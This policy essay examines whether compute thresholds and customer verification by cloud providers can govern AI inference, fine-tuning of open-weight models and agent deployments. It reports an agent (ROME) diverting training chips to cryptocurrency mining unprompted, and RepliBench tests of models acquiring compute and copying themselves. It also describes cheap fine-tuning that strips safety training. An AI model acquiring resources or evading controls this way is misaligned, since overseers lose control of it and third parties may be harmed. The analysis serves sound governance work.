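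Under the proposed remedies, developers and companies that offer models as a service would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that declared budgets work only where the provider controls the infrastructure. If a customer rents chips and installs an open-weight model, the customer decides how long it reasons.

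### The same capability with less training

A developer can also fall below a fixed threshold without using more inference, because training becomes more efficient. In an early 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 model and that future models would be much bigger. Yet most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under that figure, and Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that some of them advanced the frontier.

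"Most" leaves room for exceptions. backslashN saw the disclosure as very bad news for agreements based on monitoring computation, but the commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. A threshold of 10^26 might therefore still catch the strongest models while missing others that are nearly as strong.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale to measure progress over time. They estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. Other estimates are lower, with a range of two to six times a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and a figure of about three in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

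The table shows how much training computation the same result would need at each rate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the highest rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would fall below the European threshold in about 15 months. These rates are averages over many tests, and the computation needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly. Multiplying these gains by Ord's inference gains also risks counting some progress twice, because reasoning models may have contributed to the measured gains in efficiency.

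The *International AI Safety Report 2026* meanwhile puts growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold can therefore still cover the largest new models even as smaller developers reproduce the capabilities that originally justified it in training runs that fall below it. Whether the threshold has failed depends on whether it was meant to cover the largest models or those capabilities.

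Governments could lower the threshold regularly, but it would then cover many more customers. Ruiloba Portilla describes an international agreement, proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that would require approval for training above 10^22 operations and prohibit it above 10^24. At the H100 rate in the European Commission's example, eight chips reach 10^22 operations in a month, which many university groups and small companies can afford.

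Another idea is to replace computation with a direct measurement of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. A loss limit would reflect better pretraining methods. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and it can't measure what a customer later gains from inference. A compute provider would also have to rely on the developer to report the loss.

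### Inference has to be paid for every time

Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, long reasoning costs the user money on every question. Using it at large scale requires many chips continuously, so heavy users may be easier to find through compute providers than through a register of large training runs.

A model with 100 billion active parameters that uses 100,000 tokens per problem needs 2 × 10^11 × 10^5 = 2 × 10^16 operations for each problem, or about 40 seconds on an H100 at the Commission's rate. A billion problems take 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. To solve them in a year, a customer would need about 1,300 H100s running continuously, and probably several times more, because generating text usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does. A provider would notice a customer of that size, but the customer could split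 the work among several providers.

The companies with the most users also have the least to gain from keeping training small and making up for it with inference. Ord calculated that when deployment accounts for most of the cost, a tenfold increase in pretraining raises the total bill about threefold, because the larger model costs more to run, while a tenfold increase in inference per answer raises it nearly tenfold.

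Someone who needs only one answer needs far less computation. Ten thousand attempts at the same problem take 2 × 10^20 operations, or about 114 chip-hours. A single machine with eight H100s could finish in 14 hours, perhaps a few times longer in practice, and the job would look like any other small rental. This case concerned Ord in his revised version, and the cost of inference offers little protection against it.

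Goemans and colleagues are also unsure whether misuse would stand out. They suggest that a provider could look for unusual amounts of inference, for example when someone uses AI to search code for vulnerabilities, but doubt that such a search would remain unusual enough to notice. They think combining signals is more promising. If an automated filter flagged dangerous content and the customer's computation rose sharply at the same time, the provider might inspect selected records, unless the activity fitted the known business of a verified customer. Verification would thus also help the provider dismiss false alarms. But this approach would require some access to the content, which a company renting out raw machines normally lacks.

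Some arguments against training thresholds are about which customers a law should cover. A provider can verify the identity of a customer running a reasoning model on 1,300 rented chips the same way it would for a company training a model. To require this, a legislator only has to choose a different trigger, such as the number of chips a customer rents.

A different trigger would not help with a false identity, a front company or a provider outside the law's reach. Ord warns that the number of companies that can supply inference is growing, and a customer refused by one provider can go to another. This is a reason to cover more providers in more countries, which is harder than changing a numerical trigger.

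*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that customer checks for training usually deal with large, identifiable customers and long jobs, whereas checks for inference would have to handle enormous numbers of small, often automated requests. This difficulty is serious for a company that sells answers from a model, but much less serious for one that rents out whole machines, because it can check the customer when the rental begins instead of examining each request.

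## Fine-tuning open-weight models: from a few chip-hours to a large training run

Fine-tuning, unlike extra inference, usually counts as training in law, but jobs vary enormously in size. A company that wants a chatbot to answer in its house style might rent one chip for an afternoon. In 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used several million times as much computation to fine-tune an open-weight model until it competed with some of the best coding models of the time.

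Small and large fine-tuning jobs raise different problems for customer verification. A small job can weaken a model's safeguards without looking unusual to the compute provider. A large one can add capability that the original developer never measured, and it resembles the training runs that Egan and Heim had in mind.

### A job of about three hours

Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, the equivalent of several dozen novels. The standard estimate gives

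6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Running at 40 percent of that, it would finish the job in 10,500 seconds, or just under three hours. The job would have to be about 24 million times larger to reach 10^26 operations. The model doesn't fit in the memory of one H100, so the customer would probably use several chips for less time, or adjust only a small share of the parameters. The order of magnitude stays the same.

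Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of computation can undo that training. According to *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defense against such tampering, harmful fine-tuning takes between 1 and 1.83 GPU-hours, while turning a raw pretrained model into a comparably harmful assistant would take 500 to 2,560. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older result in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, and identifies the few who are highly motivated as the concern.

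A provider can't distinguish harmful fine-tuning from ordinary fine-tuning by the amount of compute used. Two hours on one chip, at the same price, might produce a customer-service bot or a model that no longer refuses anything.

Some people who want a model without safeguards don't have to fine-tune one. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), others have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. Someone who downloads and runs one of these models does no fine-tuning, so a verification duty triggered by fine-tuning would not cover them. In a discussion of terrorist misuse in *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) points out that the original developer can't recall the files either.

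Closed models have a similar weakness if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. It argues that restricting open-weight releases would leave the more fundamental vulnerability in place. That seems right about the models, but a company that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the job, while one that rents out only the chips can do no more than close the account, perhaps after the customer has copied the modified model elsewhere.

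### OpenAI's worst-case test

Removing refusals exposes abilities a model already has. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI studied whether fine-tuning can also add dangerous ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for chips. This attacker could not have built such a model from scratch but could afford a lot of further training.

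At an assumed price of $2.50 per H100-hour, $1 million buys 400,000 hours, or about 7 × 10^23 operations at the rate in the European Commission's example. Even $10 million would buy only about 7 percent of 10^26 operations.

The researchers made a version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there. They compared the biology model with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse. They compared the cybersecurity model only with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which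 a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The modified model scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below it on the other internal tests. On four external tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

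Training on 264 hacking-competition puzzles achieved much less. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and tool use, which training on hacking puzzles did little to fix. Other techniques added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for someone searching source code in private, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

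According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI released the original model.

OpenAI had an interest in that answer, though some of the study's choices made it harder to reach. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably understated what an attacker could already do with them. But their training data was limited and their agents used simple tools. The model had also been through extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment, so further training probably had less to add than it would in a less finished model. Wallace and colleagues warn that if each release is compared only with what is already available, a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level without any one release looking like a large advance.

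### What fine-tuning added in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did a similar fine-tuning study before releasing Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is again a relative judgment, and the comparison models had become much stronger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed models, and calls for testing open-weight models that have been fine-tuned as a malicious user might fine-tune them.

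The strongest evidence that further training can greatly improve an open-weight model comes from Composer 2, a commercial product from Cursor. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued pretraining it on a large amount of code, then applied large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The table compares percentage scores before and after this training.

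| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None given | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On CursorBench, the resulting model scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and a little below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). But Cursor built that test from its own engineers' work and trained the model in the same software environment, so a large gain there is unsurprising. The improvement on Terminal-Bench, a public test, is more convincing. The improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual almost disappears if one uses the self-reported score for the original model. Cursor clearly turned a good general model into one that programs at a frontier level, but it is less clear how far the gain extends beyond programming.

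Cursor's additional training was also larger than the original training. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Synopticon Research (2026) that it used another 15 trillion for K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, that comes to

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Press reports said the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total computation. That would mean Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 2.3 × 10^25. For its successor, Composer 2.5, BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* gives Cursor's share as 85 percent, which implies a total of about 3.9 × 10^25. These are rough figures from secondary sources, but they would have to be far too low for either model to have reached 10^26.

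More computation doesn't guarantee a better model. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune a model. The hours they used had almost no correlation with progress on benchmarks (−0.01) and a slightly negative one with human ratings of the models (−0.21). The agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two others that took about 1,000 each. Ten agents are a small sample, and 1,000 GPU-hours provides tens of thousands of times less computation than 10^26 operations. Up to 1,000 GPU-hours, though, skill and data seem to matter more than the amount of computation.

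In specialized biology models, even a very small fine-tuning job can restore a capability. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences, left data on certain viruses out of its training. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, less than an hour of fine-tuning on one H100 recovered much of what the filtering had removed. The researchers measured how well the model predicted viral sequences, which is far from being able to make a virus. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) likewise found filtering effective in protein models but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

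Such work used to require experience in computational biology, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants are lowering that requirement. To detect dangerous fine-tuning of these models, a provider would have to look for jobs as small as a single chip-hour.

### How European and Californian law count later training

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, not the one that rents out chips. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider, but only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. That company's duties then cover only its own changes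 and the data it added.

The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The one-third test applies only to modifiers other than the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a developer's own later training is always part of the same model.

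The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission still expects to assess individual cases. Its powers to enforce the duties, including by fines, began on August 2, 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes no change to the one-third test in the Digital Omnibus, which amended other parts of the Act that summer. (It dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A modifier would become a provider at 2.1 × 10^24 operations, 500,000 times as many as the three-hour job used. Cursor's estimated addition to Kimi K2.5 was about nine times the trigger. Composer 2's estimated total is also above the Act's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, so the stricter duties would probably apply.

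Because the test is relative, it allows larger additions to larger models. If the original took 10^26 operations to train, a modifier could add up to 3.3 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, nearly twice Cursor's estimated addition to Kimi K2.5. The same amount of reinforcement learning on a smaller original would easily trigger the duty. A relative test makes some sense for deciding whose model it now is, but it works less well as a measure of how much capability somebody has added.

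California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a fixed threshold, covering general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left open whether to count compute this way.

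SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions following in 2027, according to the National Law Review. It imposes duties on companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the law, and has a separate category for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Read literally, the law has the same problem as Commerce's proposal, because three hours of fine-tuning on an open-weight model already above 10^26 operations could make the customer a frontier developer. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this.

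The table applies both tests to the jobs described so far.

| Job | Operations added | EU one-third test | California's total of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour job on a 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10^18 | Far below | Far below, unless the original already exceeds it |
| Attacker with $1 million to $10 million | About 7 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^24 | Depends on the original | Below, unless the original is already close |
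| Cursor's Composer 2 | About 1.8 × 10^25 | About nine times the trigger | Below, at about 2.3 × 10^25 in total |

### What a compute provider would need to know

Neither law requires a compute provider to count anything. If a customer-verification rule used one of these tests, the provider would have to learn which model the customer started from, which it usually can't see when it rents out raw chips. The customer may not disclose the base model publicly either. Cursor did not name the base model when it launched Composer 2, and outsiders worked out that it was Kimi K2.5.

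The provider would then need to know how much computation was used to train the original model. For an open-weight model, it can estimate this if the developer has published the numbers of active parameters and training tokens. It would also need to know about changes that other people made before the customer obtained the model. A customer might download a version that somebody else had already trained heavily, with no record of the computation used.

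Finally, the provider would have to add up the customer's own work, some of which may have run elsewhere. Cursor's production training job used GPUs in three regions. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the copies of the model that attempted the programming tasks, using clusters in the United States and Europe. Cursor sent updates of only a few gigabytes each between the sites through ordinary cloud storage. A company supplying one part of such a project could record its own chip-hours accurately and still not know the total. Reinforcement learning is also harder to classify because it mixes training and inference.

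A hosted service has a much easier task. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' "hosted RL and inference platform" under a commercial agreement. A provider like Fireworks knows the model and the customer, and could ask about the rest of the project.

Providers of raw chips could simplify the European test by using its fallback figures. At the Commission's H100 rate, a third of 10^23 operations takes about 19,000 chip-hours, or 26 chips for a month. A third of 10^25 takes 1.9 million chip-hours, or about 2,600 chips for a month. A provider could use its billing records to identify customers who had used that much, and ask only those customers which model they were training and how much computation they had bought elsewhere. Some would be running inference and could say so. The provider would have to rely on honest answers,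 as it would under any version of the test that does not involve inspecting the job.

The higher threshold would cover projects like Cursor's and almost no one else, while the lower one would also cover many ordinary companies and university groups. Both are far too high to cover the three-hour job. Covering it would mean verifying practically every customer who rents a suitable chip.

### Small jobs on owned hardware

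Even then, the customer might not need to rent computing power. *RedShell* (2026), a project on AI for authorized security testing, fine-tuned its models on a local machine with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for games. Rules for cloud providers don't cover a computer in somebody's office. If malicious users can use their own machines, or download a model that others have already modified, verification would burden many legitimate customers while stopping few dangerous ones.

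The objection is strongest for small models. A gaming card has about 24 gigabytes of memory, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 just to store its parameters in the usual 16-bit format. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 16 of Nvidia's H200 data-center chips, or 8 of the newer B300s, as the hardware needed just to run the full version of Inkling. A compressed version needs half as many. Few individuals own this hardware, so anyone who wants to fine-tune one of the largest open-weight models will probably rent it. The need to rent offers less protection as efficiency gains let smaller models do more, and it has never offered much for small biology models like the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

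At $2.50 per chip-hour, the three-hour job costs about $7.50. Commerce's figure for verifying one new customer is $39, more than five times as much. Repeat customers would lower the average verification cost per job, but a provider that checks everyone would still have to ask a student for identity documents before an afternoon's experiment.

Supporters of broad checks can argue that verification is useful even when it doesn't prevent a job. If investigators already suspect someone, a provider's records could confirm what the person rented and when, and some people won't misuse an account in their own name. This argument is a good one when a model is deployed on rented servers, because an attack leaves an internet address that investigators can trace to the provider and then to the account. It is weaker for fine-tuning, because the resulting model is a file, and usually nothing in it identifies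 the chips that produced it. Investigators who find the file on a suspect's laptop may not know which provider to ask.

Records of small fine-tuning jobs would therefore help mostly when investigators already have a name or a payment to follow. Providers often hold much of that information for billing. Requiring them to keep payment and access records for a fixed period would help investigators at much lower cost than checking identity documents for every short rental, but would do less against stolen cards and false names.

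## Running open-weight models and agents on rented chips

Whoever fine-tunes a model can copy the resulting file anywhere, but running the model requires chips for as long as it is in use. A company that rents out those chips therefore has a current customer it can identify and cut off.

The usefulness of knowing a customer's name depends on who is running the model. A criminal or state group might use an open-weight model for hacking or fraud. A company might run thousands of agents for ordinary purposes and lose control of some of them. An AI system might also obtain computing power that its developer never approved. Each of these can start on far less hardware than a large training run needs.

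### The smallest useful deployment

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good model to base calculations on because it is large and close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it led the open-weight models on December 3, 2026, at a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. It is also strong at software-security work, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so hardware tests of K3 are a reasonable guide to it.

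The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for any one token. The rest still have to be in memory, because the next token may need them. Most of them take up four bits, or half a byte, which suggests

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

The actual files total 1.56 terabytes because some parts of the model use 16 bits per parameter. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 8 × 288 = 2,304 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 743 gigabytes, mostly for keeping track of requests in progress. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes, which Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) calculates is about 25 gigabytes too little to hold the model.

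The smallest practical deployment on current chips is therefore one eight-chip B300 server. vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its developers' *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives the same minimum for K3. Customers with older chips need more of them. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes running K3 on 32 H100s in four servers.

Runpod, which rents out chips, charges $71.92 an hour for the B300 server, or about $1,700 a day. It estimates that a new customer can go from an empty account to running K3 in about an hour, most of it spent downloading and loading the files.

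Spheron measured K3.1 Pro on such a server at 2,073 output tokens per second with 64 requests running at once, or 32 tokens per second for each request and 179 million a day in total. Long documents slow the server down. 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) reports a vendor's test of K3 with ten long requests at once, in which the server produced between about 160 and 540 tokens per second, depending on the software and the length of the input. Real work would probably go faster, because the test used random text, which prevents one of the usual methods for speeding up output from working.

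SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports a much higher figure, 6,083 tokens per second for each chip, but that total includes input tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* lists only about ten simultaneous sessions at a similar rate, too few to generate nearly that many tokens. Most of the tokens must therefore be input, much of it earlier text that the server has already processed and stored.

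With Spheron's figure, the standard estimate for inference gives

2 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 2,073 ≈ 4.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

Reading input is faster than writing output, and it also adds to the total. In the GPUStack test, the server read up to about 23,000 tokens per second. The table shows how long one server would take to reach the number of operations set by various training thresholds if it only wrote or only read.

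| Training threshold | Only writing | Only reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (approval, in MIRI's proposed agreement) | 9 months | 24 days |
| 10^24 (prohibition, in the same proposal) | 73 years | 7 years |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | 730 years | 66 years |
| 10^26 (California; Biden's revoked order) | 7,300 years | 660 years |

A provider that estimated operations from chip-hours would get a higher total, because it would assume the chips ran at full speed. Even at about 10^16 operations per second per chip, the server would need 40 years to reach 10^26. None of these thresholds applies to inference, and extending one of the larger ones to cover it would still miss a lone server running the best open-weight model available.

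Somewhat weaker models need less hardware. Yoneda (2026), in *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node*, served the open-weight GLM-5.1 to 90 users from one B200 server. At the other extreme, Downing (2026), in *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s*, reports that a hobbyist ran K3 at 3.11 tokens per second on a home server with two old gaming cards and Intel's Optane memory modules. The simulated cyberattack that the UK AI Security Institute describes took at least 30 million tokens. The home server would need almost four months to generate that many, and the rented server would need about four hours if the work could be split into 64 parts. Both times are probably too long, because some of those tokens would be input, but the gap explains why someone in a hurry would rent.

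### Criminal and state groups

A group that wants its own private model can afford one server at $1,700 a day. A provider that checked identities would have the customer's name and owner on file, and could refuse a customer on a sanctions list. But the best-documented cases of misused AI capacity in 2025 and 2026 involve people using somebody else's account.

In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using stolen customer keys to access its Azure OpenAI Service. It sued the group responsible, which it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customers' login details from public sources, modified the services it reached and resold access to others, who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

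Security researchers call this kind of theft "LLMjacking". Sysdig, a cloud-security company, reported in *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) that it had found more than a dozen servers passing requests through stolen accounts. One server's usage records showed about two billion tokens, which cost the account owners nearly $50,000. One rented B300 server would take eleven days to generate that many tokens.

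Thieves have also tried to rent chips with stolen accounts. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026), Sysdig describes an attacker who took over a company's Amazon cloud account in November 2025. The attacker used several AI models through the account, then started a server with eight A100 chips, costing $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after a few minutes. The chips were too old and too small for K3, and Sysdig could not determine what the server was for.

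Other groups look for models that companies have left open to the internet on their own or rented machines. Pillar Security, an AI security company, set up decoys and recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. Its *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) links the attacks to a marketplace that resold access to the models.

Identity checks at sign-up would have done little to prevent the thefts, because the accounts belonged to real customers who had passed, or could easily have passed, any check. The checks might have helped investigators find the people behind the resale, if those people had rented the servers for it in their own names. A provider could do more by protecting accounts and by asking the owner to confirm any sudden change, such as the first rental of an eight-chip server by a company that had only hosted a website. Such confirmation is also customer verification,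 done when the customer rents a lot of capacity rather than when it opens the account.

These cases may give a misleading picture of what criminals do. The victim of a stolen account gets a large bill and complains, but a criminal who rents a server, pays for it and runs an open-weight model on it gives nobody a reason to investigate. This kind of misuse could therefore be common and still rarely appear in reports. There is a little evidence that it isn't common. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Xanthorox, a tool sold to criminals as a private, custom-built model, actually ran on commercial products including Gemini. At least some criminals apparently still found it easier to use commercial models than to run their own. That could change now that the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed models.

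State groups are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organizations. Anthropic found the campaign because it monitors how customers use its models. If the same group had run Kimi K3.1 Pro on a rented server, the model's developer would not have seen the requests, and neither would any other developer. The chip provider would have had a customer's name, payment details and connection records, but without verification the name might have been invented.

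Verification matters more when customers run the model themselves, because there is little other information. It is also least reliable against these customers. A government can set up a company with genuine documents and wait months before using it. An attack leaves an internet address, but the machine that contacted the victim may not be the one running the model, so investigators may have to go through several providers before they reach the one with the useful record.

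### Thousands of agents

At Spheron's rate, 10,000 agents writing continuously would need 157 servers, or about 1,250 chips, which would cost roughly $270,000 a day at Runpod's list prices. The customer would need fewer chips because agents spend some of their time waiting for other software, but more if the agents had long histories. If each server could handle only ten agents at once, as in the GPUStack test, the customer would need 8,000 chips.

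Over a year, the 157 servers would use about 2 × 10^24 operations to generate output, which is 2 percent of the 10^26 training threshold. Even if that threshold counted inference, it would not cover a group of agents larger than the workforce of most companies.

A provider would be unlikely to overlook a customer renting 1,250 chips, though, because that customer would deal with a sales team, as a company planning a large training run would. A $39 verification check would add almost nothing to a bill of $270,000 a day.

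Verification would mainly give the provider someone to call. For this purpose, a phone number that someone answers at night is more useful than a copy of a passport. If some of the agents start attacking outside systems because of a mistake in their instructions, the provider can disconnect all 157 servers, but that would also stop the other agents' useful work, perhaps for thousands of businesses. A responsible person at the customer could find the faulty agents and stop only those.

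A provider cannot learn what a customer's agents are doing by verifying the customer's name. The customer may not fully know this itself, and a provider of raw chips knows less. For small rentals, even the number of chips does not help, since a server running 64 agents for fraud looks much like one running a chatbot for 64 employees.

### AI systems that obtain their own computing power

To keep running without its developer's approval, an AI system would need chips, a way to pay for them and a copy of its parameters. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, separately tested the skills this would take. It gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups, including obtaining money, copying model parameters and setting up a copy on a new machine. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent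 in 15 of the 20 groups. The models could set up machines at cloud providers but struggled with identity checks.

That result is out of date. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate of the best models on its self-replication tests at about 60 percent in 2025, up from around 5 percent in 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. A check that stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not stop a model of late 2026. However, the tests covered separate steps in controlled settings, and success at each step does not mean that a model would carry out the whole sequence, or try to.

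In at least one case outside such tests, a model used chips for a purpose its developers had not approved. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of an agent called ROME at the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team first took it for an ordinary break-in. When they compared the times of the traffic with their training records, they found that the agent, without being asked, had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the chips to mining cryptocurrency.

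No identity check would have affected what ROME did, because it used chips that its developers already had. Nor would a check affect an agent that rented extra servers through the cloud account of the company using it, because the company is already a verified customer and the new servers would appear on its bill like any others. Spending limits would help in that case, as would requiring a person to approve each new rental above a certain size.

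Verification could matter if an AI system tried to open its own account. An AI system has no legal identity, so requiring one means that some person or company must take responsibility for the account. Checks on criminals are useful partly because they leave a record for later, but a false name recorded for an AI system identifies no one, so the check helps only if it prevents the account from opening. Commerce's "reasonable belief" standard might not have produced a check that strict, and the check would have to apply to every customer, since nobody knows in advance which applicant is not a person.

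The cost of hardware also offers some protection. Running a copy of a model the size of K3.1 Pro takes a whole B300 server, and therefore a source of $1,700 a day. A smaller model could cost much less to run.

### The customers behind the customer

The chip provider's direct customer is often an inference company, which rents servers, runs open-weight models on them and sells the output to thousands of users. MapleHill Labs' *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 companies selling access to K3 in October, with prices starting at $9 per million output tokens. At that price, a user can buy ten million output tokens for about $90 without renting a chip, and the chip provider won't know that the user exists.

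One company may own the chips, another rent them out, a third sell inference and a fourth build an app on top. If each verifies only its direct customer, the chip owner's record doesn't identify the person using the app, even if it is accurate.

A look-through duty would require the chip provider to identify the people behind its direct customer, which could mean the customer's owners or its users. Egan and Heim's scheme and Commerce's 2024 proposal both included the owners, who are usually a handful of people and rarely change. A duty to identify users is much harder to defend, because it could mean collecting millions of names, including those of people who send one request and never return.

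The chip provider has no dealings with these users and cannot tell whether the list it receives is complete. It also could not easily match a name to a job, because one server handles requests from dozens of people at once. The provider may also compete with its own customers. Runpod, for example, rents out whole servers for K3 and also sells K3 by the token, so a look-through duty would require it to collect the names of its customers' customers. Two or more companies would then hold each user's details, when one would be enough.

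Placing the duty on the inference company avoids most of this. It already has an account and a payment method for each user, sees more of what they do than the chip provider can, and can cut off one user without disturbing the rest. After an attack, only the inference company could identify who sent a particular request.

But there are many inference companies, some small or in countries without such a law. A careless company might not verify its customers, and a dishonest one might exist only to hide its single real user. The chip provider would see a verified company with a plausible business, so the duty to verify users cannot rest on the inference company alone.

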